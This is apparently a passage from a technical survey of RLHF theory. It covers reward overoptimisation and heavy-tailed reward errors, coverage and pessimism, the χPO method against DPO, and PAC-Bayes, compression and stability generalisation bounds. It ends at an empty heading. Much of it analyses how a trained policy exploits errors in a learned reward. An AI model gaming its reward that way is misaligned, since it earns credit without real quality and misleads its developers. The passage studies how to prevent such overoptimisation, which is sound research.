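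Kwa and colleagues tested whether a real reward model has heavy tails. They scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found a roughly normal distribution. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that output the highest-scoring sequence they found in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it cannot rule out sequences with more extreme scores, but this reward model did not appear to be a case of catastrophic Goodhart.

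Heavy tails therefore do not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think that the errors depend on quality, and that features which wrongly raise the proxy score also tend to make a response worse. They add that even under heavy tails, training may not find the low-divergence policies in the theorem, and that bounding the reward prevents the problem. A reward of 0 or 1 from an automatic answer checker is already bounded. However, clipping a reward whose real stakes are heavy-tailed, such as trading profit, creates a new error, because the policy is then penalised no more for a very large loss than for one at the clipping limit.

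### Coverage and pessimism

Even a bounded reward can be wrong on responses that the data do not cover. Let ε² be the average squared reward error over the reference model's responses, after removing errors that are the same for every response to a prompt. Training on preference pairs can make ε small. What matters afterwards is the error on the new policy's responses, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

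E_π[|Δ|] ≤ ε √C(π),

where Δ is the reward error and C(π) is the coverage coefficient, the average of π/π_ref over the policy's responses.

If the learned policy π̂ simply maximises the learned reward, its true reward falls short of that of a good policy π* by at most ε√C(π*) + ε√C(π̂). C(π*) can be small if the data represent π* well. C(π̂) is harder to bound because π̂ is not fixed in advance, and maximisation favours responses with large positive reward errors. The only safe assumption is all-policy coverage, which means that every policy in the class has a small coefficient.

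Pessimism removes the second term by deducting an allowance for uncertainty from each estimated reward. Suppose response A has an average rating of 0.5 over 1,000 ratings and response B has 0.8 over two. Ordinary maximisation chooses B. With a deduction of one over the square root of the number of ratings, A scores 0.47 and B scores 0.09, so a pessimistic learner chooses A. Such a learner may miss a good response that the data barely contain, but it performs nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

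Huang and colleagues credit Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) with showing the difference for preference data. When a policy's log probabilities are linear in known features, ordinary RLHF and DPO need all-policy coverage, while a pessimistic estimator needs coverage only of the policy it is compared with. The pessimistic estimator deducts more from a response's estimated reward the further the response's features are from those in the data. A language model has no short list of known features, and nobody knows how to compute a faithful deduction for each of its possible responses. The question is therefore whether a penalty on the policy can serve the same purpose.

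### Why KL is too weak

A penalty could replace the deduction if it always grew at least as fast as the possible reward error, but KL divergence grows more slowly. By Jensen's inequality, KL(π ‖ π_ref) is at most log C(π), whereas the possible error grows like √C(π). If the coverage coefficient is one million, the KL divergence is at most 14, while the square root is 1,000. For any fixed β, a policy that moves far enough from the data can therefore gain more from reward errors than it loses to the penalty.

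Huang and colleagues define chi-squared divergence so that it equals (C(π) − 1)/2. When the penalty has weight β, the learned policy's possible error minus its penalty is ε√C − βC/2, apart from a constant. This difference is at most ε²/(2β), however large C becomes. The penalty therefore acts as pessimism without requiring uncertainty estimates for individual responses.

With rewards between 0 and R, the ratio of the optimal policy to the reference policy, π_opt/π_ref, can reach about e^(R/β) under reverse KL. Huang and colleagues use the sum of chi-squared and KL divergence, which limits the ratio to about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

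The three-response example shows the effect on a small scale, again with β = 0.1:

| Penalty | First response | Second response | Third response | Average reward | C(π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.0003 | 0.013 | 0.986 | 0.99 | 9.7 |
| Chi-squared | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 5.0 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 4.0 |

The stronger penalties keep the policy much closer to the data. They also reduce the average reward, with no offsetting benefit because the example has no reward error.

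### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues build the mixed penalty into DPO and call the method χPO. DPO compares the log ratios of the two responses in a pair. χPO replaces log z by the link function

φ(z) = z + log z, with z = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x),

and its loss for one pair is

−log σ( clip[ βφ(z_w) − βφ(z_l) ] ),

where z_w belongs to the preferred response, z_l to the other, and the clip keeps the difference between −2R and 2R. In code this changes about one line of DPO.

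The link function comes from the same derivation as DPO. For a penalty of the form E_ref[f(π/π_ref)], if the optimal policy gives every response some probability, it satisfies r = βf′(π_opt/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Writing z for the ratio π_opt/π_ref, the chi-squared part of the penalty contributes z to f′(z) and the KL part contributes log z, apart from constants.

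Without the KL part, the proviso can fail. In the table, the pure chi-squared optimum gives the first response probability zero. Inverting the formula for that policy gives a reward difference of 0.17 between the first and second responses, but the true difference is 0.5. The logarithm goes to minus infinity at zero, so any positive weight on KL keeps the probability of every response above zero and the formula exact. Huang and colleagues prove nearly the same guarantee for every KL weight between 0 and 1, measured relative to the chi-squared weight.

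Their main theorem assumes realisability, here meaning that the policy class Π contains the optimum of the mixed objective, and that the differences βφ(z) − βφ(z′) between two responses never exceed some V. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, χPO falls short of any comparison policy π* in true expected reward by at most a constant times

V e^(2R) √(C* L/n) + βC* + V² e^(4R) L/(βn),

where C* is the coverage coefficient of π*, L = log(|Π|/δ) and n is the number of preference pairs.

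The first term is the reward error on the responses of π*, which shrinks as data accumulate. The second is bias, which arises because the penalty lowers the apparent value of π*, and more data reduces it only if β also falls. The third is overoptimisation, the reward that π̂ appears to gain through errors, and it grows as β falls. None of the terms includes the coverage of π̂, because the penalty cancels it. The exponentials come from learning from comparisons, as in the previous section.

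Choosing β in proportion to 1/√(C*n) balances the last two terms and makes the whole bound of order √(C*/n). This rate is slow because the theorem measures plain reward. In the previous section, the sample size needed under chi-squared penalties did not depend on coverage, but Zhao and colleagues proved that result for the penalised objective, in which the divergence of π* lowers the value of π* instead of adding bias.

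The bound is far too loose to plan a training run. With rewards between 0 and 1, V = 2, C* = 2, only 1,100 candidate policies and 95% confidence, the explicit constants in the paper's appendix imply that guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 takes more than two billion preference pairs. With the 92,900 pairs in the summarisation dataset that Huang and colleagues use, the bound allows a gap of roughly 15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem does, however, establish which policies the data must cover.

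### An example where no β helps DPO

Huang and colleagues also construct a problem on which DPO does badly at every β. A prompt has four responses. The reference model gives probability 1/2 to a baseline response, 1/(2n) to each of two rare responses, and the rest to a poor response. The baseline has reward 1/2 and the poor response has reward 0. One rare response has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, and the two candidate reward functions differ in which one has reward 1.

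With n = 100 preference pairs, there is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and training may produce the wrong one. No method can identify the good rare response in that case, but a sensible method should do about as well as always giving the baseline, which has a coverage coefficient of only 2.

With the same wrong reward function and β = 0.1, DPO gives the bad rare response 60% of the time and falls 0.30 short of the baseline, while χPO gives it 3% of the time and falls 0.03 short.

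A larger β would prevent overoptimisation on this prompt, so the full construction adds a second prompt, on which the baseline is better than the other responses by only log 2/(2 log n), or 0.075 when n = 100. With any β above 1/(2 log n), the regularisation is too strong for such a small difference, and DPO gives the better response at most two thirds of the time. Any smaller β leads to overoptimisation on the first prompt. The loss at the best β is therefore at least of order 1/log n, compared with 1/√n for χPO. Halving a loss of order 1/log n requires squaring the amount of data, while quadrupling it is enough to halve one of order 1/√n.

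This construction shows that DPO has no guarantee based on the coverage of a single policy. It does not give a fixed problem that DPO never learns, because its rewards and reference probabilities change with n.

### Adding a supervised loss

Some developers add a supervised term to DPO that raises the likelihood of responses from the data. Huang and colleagues cite three 2024 papers that derive such a loss from pessimism. The derivation starts with the policy that does best under the least favourable of the reward functions that fit the data reasonably well. This policy has a good guarantee under single-policy coverage but is hard to compute. Swapping the maximum over policies with the minimum over rewards, so that one first finds the least favourable reward and then its optimal policy, leads to the DPO loss plus a supervised loss.

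The swap is valid if the class of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its members. Since DPO expresses rewards through policies, this is also a condition on the policy class. The four-response example shows how the swap can fail without convexity. When neither rare response appears in the data, the two candidate rewards are equally unfavourable after the swap, so the method may pick the wrong one. The supervised term doesn't help, because it takes the same value for both. If the class also contained the average of the two rewards, which gives each rare response a reward of 1/2, that average would be the least favourable reward. Its optimal policy would give the rare responses hardly more probability than the reference model does.

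Neural networks do not form a convex class, because averaging the outputs of two networks generally gives a function that no single network of the same size can represent. The guarantee for the supervised term therefore does not extend to language models, though the term may still help in practice. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO fails on the two-prompt problem with or without the term.

### The summarisation experiment

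Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. They trained Pythia-1b, a model with one billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged its summaries of 512 posts against the summaries in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of wins, averaged over three runs:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
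| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

DPO collapses under a weak penalty and χPO does not, as the theory predicts. But the same β is a much stronger penalty in χPO, so comparing the methods row by row favours χPO. At their best settings, χPO has a win rate of 56.5% and DPO 55.8%, a difference well within the noise. The experiment supports the claim that χPO tolerates a badly chosen β or too much training, but provides little evidence that it produces a better model when β and the amount of training are well chosen.

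The tested method also differs from the one in the theorem. For numerical stability, Huang and colleagues replaced z in the link function with a clipped power of z, and searched over the exponent and the weight of the logarithm. The chosen values vary between rows of the table, and they did no comparable search for the DPO runs.

### The price of a stronger penalty

The most direct drawback of a chi-squared penalty is bias. At a given β, it limits how far the policy moves from the reference model even where the reward model is right, as the three-response example shows. Reducing β removes the bias, but how far it can safely be reduced depends on the true reward and on C*, the coverage of the best policy worth competing with. Huang and colleagues state that they do not know how to choose this β from the data. Held-out preference pairs do not solve the problem, because they also come from the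 reference model and contain little information about the responses that a policy further from it would give.

Setting β in proportion to 1/√n avoids the choice. The guarantee then holds against every comparison policy at once, but the gap is of order C*/√n instead of √(C*/n). For C* = 100, reaching the same gap takes 100 times as much data.

Collecting new comparisons is often the better remedy, since it fills gaps in the data instead of avoiding them. In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, Wei, Guo and colleagues study DPO-style methods that choose which responses to compare next. They prove guarantees with no coverage term, in a setting that also limits the average cost of the responses, such as harmfulness.

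Single-policy coverage is also not enough when preferences can be cyclic. Without a Bradley-Terry reward, there may be no best response, so theorists look for a minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which the data cover a minimax winner well, with no probability ratio above 2. For any algorithm and any number of samples, some opponent is expected to beat the learned policy at least 53% of the time on at least one of the two problems.

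A minimax winner is hard to recognise because doing so requires knowing how it fares against every opponent, including those the data do not cover. A repeated version of χPO, in which the policy plays against its own earlier versions, has a guarantee under a stronger coverage condition. For every policy, the data must cover some opponent that does nearly as well against that policy as any opponent could. This is weaker than covering all policies, but a developer with a fixed dataset has no obvious way to check it.

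## PAC-Bayes bounds for policies trained on learned rewards

A policy usually scores better on its training prompts than on new ones, because training selected it for doing well on those prompts. PAC-Bayes bounds limit this difference in terms of how far training moved the model's weights. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and Bayes refers to the prior and posterior distributions in the bound.) The bounds are vacuous for most language models, but since 2023 researchers have made some of them informative by compressing the changes that training makes. In RLHF the score also depends on a learned reward, and compressing the policy doesn't reduce errors in that reward.

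### From one policy to every policy

If someone chooses a policy before seeing the prompts, Hoeffding's inequality is enough. Suppose the score on each prompt lies in an interval of width w. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average over n independent prompts is then within

w √(log(2/δ)/(2n))

of the true average. For scores between 0 and 1, 10,000 prompts and 95% confidence, this is 0.014.

Training chooses the policy after seeing the prompts, and among billions of possible policies some do well on any given sample by luck. To account for this, we divide the failure probability δ among the policies before seeing the prompts, giving each policy h a share δP(h), where the P(h) sum to at most one. Hoeffding's inequality then holds for all policies at once, with log(2/δ) replaced by log(2/δ) + log(1/P(h)). Theorists call P the prior, though it need not represent beliefs. The bound holds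 for any prior that does not depend on the prompts, but it is tight only if P(h) is large for the policy that training selects.

Network weights vary continuously, so a typical prior gives every individual policy a share of zero. PAC-Bayes therefore bounds the average score of a random policy drawn from a distribution Q over weights, the posterior, and KL(Q ‖ P) replaces log(1/P(h)). The proof that Tang and colleagues use starts from an inequality that holds for any function F of the weights:

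E_Q[F] ≤ KL(Q ‖ P) + log E_P[exp(F)].

Let F be λ times the generalisation gap of each policy. Because the prior does not depend on the prompts, the expected value of E_P[exp(F)] over random prompt samples is at most exp(λ²w²/(8n)). By Markov's inequality, E_P[exp(F)] exceeds 1/δ times this value with probability at most δ. Dividing by λ and choosing the best λ gives

gap(Q) ≤ w √((KL(Q ‖ P) + log(1/δ))/(2n)).

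The last step is not quite rigorous, because the best λ depends on Q, and so on the prompts, but Markov's inequality applies only if λ is fixed beforehand. Rigorous versions add roughly log √(2n) to the numerator, which is 5 nats for 10,000 prompts. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Tang and colleagues leave this term out, which makes little difference to any of the numbers below.

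If P and Q are normal distributions with the same standard deviation s for every weight, with P centred on the old weights θ₀ and Q on the new weights θ, the complexity term KL(Q ‖ P) is ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2s²). For a model with a billion weights, moving each one by only 4.5% of s makes this term about a million nats. A larger s reduces the term, but the bound then applies to policies with more random noise in their weights, and too much noise ruins a language model.

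The KL divergence in the complexity term compares distributions over weights, while the KL penalty in the RLHF objective compares the probabilities of responses. A policy's response probabilities can stay close to the reference model's even when its weights are far from the reference model's, so a large β does not guarantee a small complexity term.

### Three errors in an RLHF score

Tang and colleagues apply this to the score that a developer can actually compute. The developer takes n prompts, samples K responses (rollouts) to each from the policy, and averages

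r̂(x, y) − β clip(log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), −τ, τ),

where r̂ is the learned reward and τ is the clipping threshold. The quantity of interest is J(π), with the true reward and the exact KL penalty. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1. Changing the finite sample to an infinite one, then removing the clipping, then replacing the learned reward by the true one leads from the first quantity to the second, and each change has its own error. For a policy fixed in advance, the total error is at most

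(1 + 2βτ)(√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK))) + A(π) ε + β E[(|ℓ| − τ)₊].

The first term is the sampling error from prompts and rollouts. The second is the reward-shift error, where ε is the root-mean-square error of the learned reward on its training data and A(π) measures how far the policy has moved from that data. The third is the clipping error, where ℓ is the log ratio of a response and (|ℓ| − τ)₊ is the amount by which |ℓ| exceeds the threshold τ.

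With 10,000 prompts, 4 rollouts per prompt, β = 0.1, τ = 10 and 95% confidence, the factor 1 + 2βτ is 3, because the clipped penalty can add or subtract up to 1. The sampling term is then 0.067.

For a policy chosen with the help of the same prompts, the data-dependent theorem adds the complexity cost inside both square roots and replaces log(4/δ) by log(8/δ). The other terms become averages over the posterior. With the same settings:

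| Complexity cost (nats) | Example | Sampling term |
|---|---|---|
| none | Policy fixed in advance | 0.067 |
| 4.6 | Best of 100 existing checkpoints | 0.10 |
| 100 | | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | A billion weights moved by 4.5% of s | 32 |

The clipped objective has a range of only 3, so the last bound is vacuous. Bringing it down to 0.33 would take about 100 million prompts. The theorem is much more useful for model selection. If a developer saves 100 checkpoints and uses fresh prompts to pick the best, the prior can give each checkpoint equal probability, which makes the KL term log 100.

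Tang and colleagues also estimate the complexity term for ordinary training by treating the last stage of stochastic gradient descent as a random walk around a local optimum. The weights then follow a normal distribution that narrows as the learning rate falls. Once this distribution is much narrower than the prior, each tenfold cut in the learning rate adds about 1.15 nats per weight to the complexity term. For a billion weights, that is more than a billion nats, so the explicit formula does not make the bound informative for a large model.

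Li and colleagues avoid the prior by bounding how much a single training prompt can change the result, but they assume a linear reward.

### The reward-shift term

The reward-shift error comes from the same Cauchy-Schwarz argument as the bound ε√C(π) in the previous section. If the policy and the preference data use the same distribution of prompts, A(π) is the square root of the coverage coefficient C(π). If A(π) = 10, which means C(π) = 100, a reward error of 0.1 gives a bound of 1, the whole reward scale.

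For the exact optimum, the earlier limit of e^(1/β) on π/π_ref means that A(π) is at most e^5, or about 148, at β = 0.1. With this factor, guaranteeing a reward-shift error below 0.1 would require a root-mean-square reward error below 0.0007. A larger β lowers the limit on A(π), which is the main way regularisation helps in the theorem, but it also makes the bound worse through the sampling term.

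When the prompts differ too, A(π) is at most a prompt factor times the policy factor at the worst prompt. If coding questions make up 1% of the preference data but half of users' questions, the prompt factor is 5, so even an unchanged policy could have a reward-shift error of 0.5 when ε = 0.1. Collecting preferences on the same mix of prompts that users send would remove this factor without changing the policy.

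The theorem assumes that A(π) is finite. This holds for responses of limited length when tokens are sampled from the full softmax, which gives every token some probability, although A(π) may still be huge. The assumption can fail if the data-collecting model discarded unlikely tokens when sampling, as many deployed systems do. Any response containing a discarded token then has probability zero in the data, and the bound is infinite if the new policy can produce such a response.

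A more basic difficulty is that nobody can measure ε from preference pairs. A learned reward that is 0.3 too high for every response fits the pairs as well as the true reward does, yet its ε is 0.3. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise labels typically do not reveal ε and assume only that it is bounded.

Measuring each reward relative to the reference model's average on the same prompt would remove the unknown constant. The bound would then apply to the policy's improvement over the reference model, which is what most developers want to know. The remaining error is hard to estimate because a reward model's loss on held-out pairs combines its mistakes with disagreement among annotators, and separating the two requires several labels for the same pair.

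The share of pairs that a reward model ranks wrongly is easier to measure. *VRM* (2026) gives a PAC-Bayes bound on this share for a reward model with latent variables. However, correct rankings do not imply a small ε. If three responses have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, a model that assigns them 0, 0.01 and 1 ranks every pair correctly but is off by 0.49 on the middle one.

### Choosing the clipping threshold

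A higher threshold τ reduces the clipping error but widens the range of the score, which loosens the sampling bound. Write α for the sum of the two square roots in the fixed-policy theorem. Raising τ by a small amount h adds 2βαh to the sampling term and removes βh P(|ℓ| > τ) from the clipping term. The two balance when

P(|ℓ| > τ) = 2α.

The best threshold therefore clips a fraction 2α of the responses, whatever β is. In the example α is 0.022, so the rule clips the 4.4% of responses with the largest log ratios. With 100 prompts it would clip 44%, and with fewer than 20 it would set τ to zero and leave out the penalty entirely.

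A fixed threshold can be far too low because ℓ is a sum over the tokens of a response. If the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 30, clipping ℓ at 10 understates the penalty by at least β(30 − 10) = 2, which is twice the reward scale. Clipping also alters the gradient, which is a separate problem for convergence.

The rule is best treated as a starting point, because it minimises an upper bound that depends on the largest possible score and ignores how much scores vary. Suppose the log ratios are normally distributed with mean 30 and standard deviation 3. The rule then sets τ at about 35, and the sampling term is 0.18, but the penalty's actual standard error over 10,000 prompts would be at most 0.003, even without clipping. Tang and colleagues also point out that their theorems require a fixed τ, so a threshold is only a heuristic if it is computed from the evaluation sample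 rather than a separate one.

### How many rollouts per prompt

If every rollout takes the same amount of compute, one per prompt is best. In the example, spreading the 40,000 rollouts over 40,000 prompts instead of 10,000 reduces the sampling term from 0.067 to 0.044, because extra rollouts on the same prompt don't reduce the error that comes from sampling the prompts.

In practice the model processes a prompt once and can reuse that work for every rollout. If processing a prompt costs c₁ and generating a response costs c₂, the bound is smallest at

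K = max(1, (c₁/c₂)^(2/3)).

This gives four rollouts when a long document makes the prompt take eight times as much compute as the response, and one for a short question with a long answer. Tang and colleagues also derive a version that uses measured variances, in which K is about √(c₁/c₂) times the ratio of the standard deviation within prompts to that between prompts.

Both rules concern the resources needed to measure a policy. Many training algorithms need several rollouts per prompt regardless, because they compute each update by comparing responses to the same prompt.

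### Rollouts that depend on the policy

Prompts exist before training, but each policy under evaluation generates its own rollouts. This complicates the data-dependent theorem, which has to hold for all policies at once. In their appendix, Tang and colleagues treat the rollouts as independent given the weights, apply Hoeffding's lemma, and average over the prior. Averaging requires a single random experiment that determines every policy's rollouts, and the proof does not specify one.

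Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, supply a suitable construction. Before looking at any policy, they draw an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution for every token in the vocabulary at each position in the response. At each position, they divide the model's token scores by the sampling temperature, add the random numbers, and choose the token with the highest total. This gives exactly the same distribution as ordinary sampling. The response is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the weights, so the same noise determines what every policy would have answered. This construction would also complete the argument of Tang and colleagues.

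For a single final policy, a simpler option is to sample new rollouts after training, when the policy is fixed. The rollout part of the error then needs no complexity term, but the prompt part still needs one because the policy has already learned from the prompts.

### Bounds from compression

The table above shows that an informative bound needs a small complexity term. One way to keep the term small is to use a prior that gives more probability to policies with short descriptions. If a computer can reconstruct the trained model from a file of C bits, a suitable prior makes the term at most C log 2 + 2 log C nats. The reconstruction program can include the original model, so the file needs to contain only the changes that training made.

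Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, used this approach to obtain the first informative bounds for language model pretraining. They trained GPT-2 models by adjusting only a small vector of numbers, which a fixed random matrix expanded into low-rank changes to the initial weights. They then rounded these numbers to a few distinct values and compressed them. Next-token loss has no upper limit, so they bounded it by mixing the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing, which keeps every token's probability above a known minimum.

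The best bound for the smallest model was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The compressed model's validation loss was 10.53 bits, so the bound was high mainly because the model itself predicted poorly. Ordinary training reached a loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76 bits. The compressed models often wrote ungrammatical text.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to good models by counting tokens instead of documents. Tokens within a document depend on each other, so the proof uses martingales, sequences of random errors that average zero given everything that came before. A model with 70 billion weights at 2 bits each takes 140 billion bits, but the dataset had 1.2 trillion tokens, so the square root in the bound is only 0.2. The bound covers new next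 tokens only in contexts from the training data. Chat-tuned versions had looser bounds, because chat tuning makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

Counting tokens does not enlarge the sample for preference data, because an annotator gives one verdict on a pair of responses, however many tokens they contain. With 100,000 pairs, the trained parameters must fit in a file of about 2,900 bits to keep the complexity part of a bound below 0.1. LoRA, the usual method of low-rank fine-tuning, adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. A common rank-16 setup for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 8.4 million trainable parameters. Stored at 16 bits each, they would give a bound of about 22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

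Other work on low-rank fine-tuning does not count bits. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) shows that when some of the low-rank factors are random, the generalisation gap is of order √(rank/N) for N examples, up to logarithmic factors, and proves a matching lower bound. This rate leaves the constants unspecified, so a developer cannot use it to check whether a particular bound is vacuous. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) reports non-vacuous bounds for rank-16 Llama 2 adapters, but these are token-level bounds.

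### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Zhu and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for reinforcement learning on a model with billions of parameters. They used automatically checked tasks in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. A teacher model first learned each task through an ordinary LoRA adapter. A student with only 3,984 trainable parameters, each rounded to one of five levels, then learned to imitate the teacher. The bound depends only on the final student, so the teacher can be as complex as necessary.

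The students' files were 3,426 to 7,987 bits long. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, and the lower bounds were 6 to 11 percentage points below the students' measured accuracy. For mathematics, with a 7,726-bit file and 456,285 prompts, the complexity term of the bound was 0.086, and measuring accuracy on a subsample of 4,096 prompts added 0.022. All four bounds exceeded the original model's accuracy, by 9 to 51 percentage points.

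The compression bound is still an inefficient way to measure accuracy. If the researchers had kept 4,096 prompts out of training, Hoeffding's inequality would have given a margin of about 0.02 for prompt sampling, with no compression. The advantages of the compression bound are that training can use all the data and that the result gives a reason why the policy generalises.

It is also doubtful that the prior here is independent of the training prompts. The reconstruction program includes the original model, so that model must not depend on the prompts. However, the model, Qwen3.5-4B, appeared in February 2026, and the mathematics problems come from a public collection released in 2024. If pretraining included some of these problems, the original model may already do better on them than on new ones, which the bound does not account for. Developers who fine-tune a preference-optimised model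 face the same problem if they reuse prompts from its earlier training.

### What a preference objective would need

Zhu and colleagues used neither a KL penalty nor a learned reward, though their method could handle the penalty. With their mathematics file and prompts, 4 rollouts per prompt, β = 0.1 and τ = 10, Tang and colleagues' sampling term would be 0.35 on an objective with a range of 3. Collecting half a million prompts is feasible because the reward model scores the responses, so the prompts need no human labels. It is unknown whether such a small file can hold what a model learns from preference training.

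The DPO loss is harder to bound because it has no useful upper limit. Mixing uniform guessing into the policy would limit the loss, but the limit grows with response length. With 500-token responses, a vocabulary of 100,000, 10% uniform guessing and β = 0.1, the loss on one pair could reach about 1,400. Even with an 80-bit file and 100,000 pairs, the bound would exceed the measured loss by 25, while a policy identical to the reference model has a loss of only 0.69. One could instead bound how often the policy's log ratios rank a pair wrongly, since that error is 0 or 1. But this bound would apply to responses in the preference data, and the policy may write different ones.

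The reward-shift term remains in either case. A policy with a very short description can still favour responses that the reward model overrates, and it will do so as reliably on new prompts as on the training prompts.

The closest work on the reward side concerns safety judges, models that classify a response as safe or unsafe. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, fine-tuned five such models with tiny adapters. Their smallest worked case is an 8-billion-parameter judge whose 32 trained numbers take 64 bits to store. One shared 16-bit scale brings the total to 80 bits, whereas a separate scale for each layer would add 512. If such a judge were wrong on 5% of 10,000 training examples, their formula would guarantee a true error of at most about 8%. Across their experiments, the tightness of the bounds depended more on the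 size of the adaptation than on the size of the underlying model.

The guarantee holds only for responses from one generator whose weights, system prompt, sampling method and distribution of prompts stay fixed. If the judge supplies the reward during training, the guarantee stops applying as soon as the policy changes. Cauchy-Schwarz could extend it to the new policy, but with A(π) = 10 an error of 8% becomes a vacuous bound of 2.8. Lamb and colleagues instead require a new certificate whenever the generator changes, which means labelling responses from the new policy.

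## Generalisation bounds from stability and from short training

A PAC-Bayes bound must account for every policy that training might have selected, so it is informative only when the trained model has a short description. Studying the training process can avoid this limitation. If replacing one training prompt barely changes the trained policy, the training score is a reasonable estimate of the true score, however many parameters the model has. If training is short enough, one can also track each preference pair throughout training and prove that new pairs behave the same way. Researchers have proved both kinds of theorem for preference training, but only for models whose internal features stay fixed.

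### What stability means

Let f_S(x) be the penalised score, on prompt x, of a policy trained on the set of prompts S. Let S′ be S with one prompt x₁ replaced by a new prompt x′. A training algorithm has stability s if f_S(x) and f_S′(x) differ by at most s for every prompt x and every such S and S′. An algorithm that memorises a good answer to each training prompt has a large s, because removing a prompt also removes its answer.

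Since x₁ and x′ come from the same distribution, the average of f_S(x₁), a score on a training prompt, equals the average of f_S′(x′). The expected difference between the training score and the true score is therefore

E[f_S′(x′) − f_S(x′)],

which compares two policies on the same prompt and cannot exceed s. A version that holds with probability 1 − δ multiplies s by log n · log(1/δ), up to a constant, and adds a sampling error of order 1/√n.

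### One optimum for every sample

Li and colleagues apply this idea to the objective with a reverse KL penalty. They assume a linear reward, r(x, y) = θ*·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a vector of d known features, scaled here to have length at most 1. The policies have the matching form

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(θ·φ(x, y)/β),

so θ = θ* gives the optimal policy. Training uses the true reward of every response. The gradient of the training objective is then

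∇J_S(θ) = V_S(θ)(θ* − θ)/β,

where V_S(θ) is the covariance matrix of the features under the current policy, averaged over the training prompts.

This gradient is zero at θ* for every possible set of prompts. The same θ* is best for all of them, so fitting one prompt never requires a worse fit to another. Li and colleagues prove that every point where the gradient vanishes is a global maximum on the sample and gives the same policy as θ* on the training prompts. Such a policy can be wrong only on new prompts, and only along feature directions in which the responses to the training prompts did not vary.

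For the same reason, stability improves with training in the problem of Li and colleagues. Replacing one of n prompts changes the gradient by an amount of order 1/n, and two runs whose data differ in that prompt approach the same θ* along the directions that the data cover, so they also approach each other. By contrast, the stability bound that Hardt, Recht and Singer gave in 2016 for stochastic gradient descent on general non-convex losses gets worse with every step, because two runs whose data differ in one example can move further apart each time they use that example.

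### The rates and their constants

The main theorem needs a feature-coverage assumption. Any feature vector, for any prompt and response, must split into a part within the covered directions and a leftover whose length shrinks like 1/n. Ignoring logarithms, the suboptimality gaps are then:

| Training method | Gap after T steps | Steps to reach order 1/√n | Steps for 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
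| Exact optimum on the sample | n^(−1/2) | | |
| Gradient ascent | T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2) | n² | 10^10 |
| Stochastic gradient ascent | T^(−1/8) + n^(−1/2) | n⁴ | 10^20 |

The exponents are small because the proof starts from the smallest gradient over T steps, which is of order T^(−1/2) for gradient ascent and T^(−1/4) for the stochastic version, and then applies Pinsker's inequality, which introduces another square root. The bounds apply to the iterate with the smallest gradient over the whole training set, but developers usually keep the last iterate. Finding the one with the smallest gradient takes a full pass over the data at every step. The stochastic algorithm in the theorem samples only the prompts and averages exactly over all responses to each one, whereas real training relies on a few noisy rollouts.

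The n^(−1/2) rate that Li and colleagues call dimension-free has a constant that depends on the inverse of the smallest feature variance among the covered directions. For features of length at most 1, the variances in m covered directions sum to at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/m. The stability bound is therefore at best of order √(m/n), which still depends on dimension through m.

A small β makes the constant worse. If two responses differ in reward by 1, the variance of the optimal policy's choice between them is 0.20 at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the policy nearly always chooses the better response, and the variance falls to 0.00005. Li and colleagues divide the reward by β and then set β to 1, so their stated rates don't show this effect.

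A shorter argument gives better rates from the same assumptions. A policy at a stationary point θ̂ is the exact optimum for the reward θ̂·φ, whose error is Δ = (θ̂ − θ*)·φ. Only the leftover part of φ contributes to Δ, so |Δ| is of order 1/n. By the same reasoning that produced the fast rate for KL-penalised objectives, the gap is at most the largest value of Δ²/(2β). It is therefore of order 1/(βn²), with no factor of m. If the smallest variance is bounded below, the terms in T also improve, to 1/T for gradient ascent and T^(−1/2) for the stochastic version. The coverage assumption is thus the difficult part of the problem, since everything else follows easily from it.

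### How plausible is the coverage assumption?

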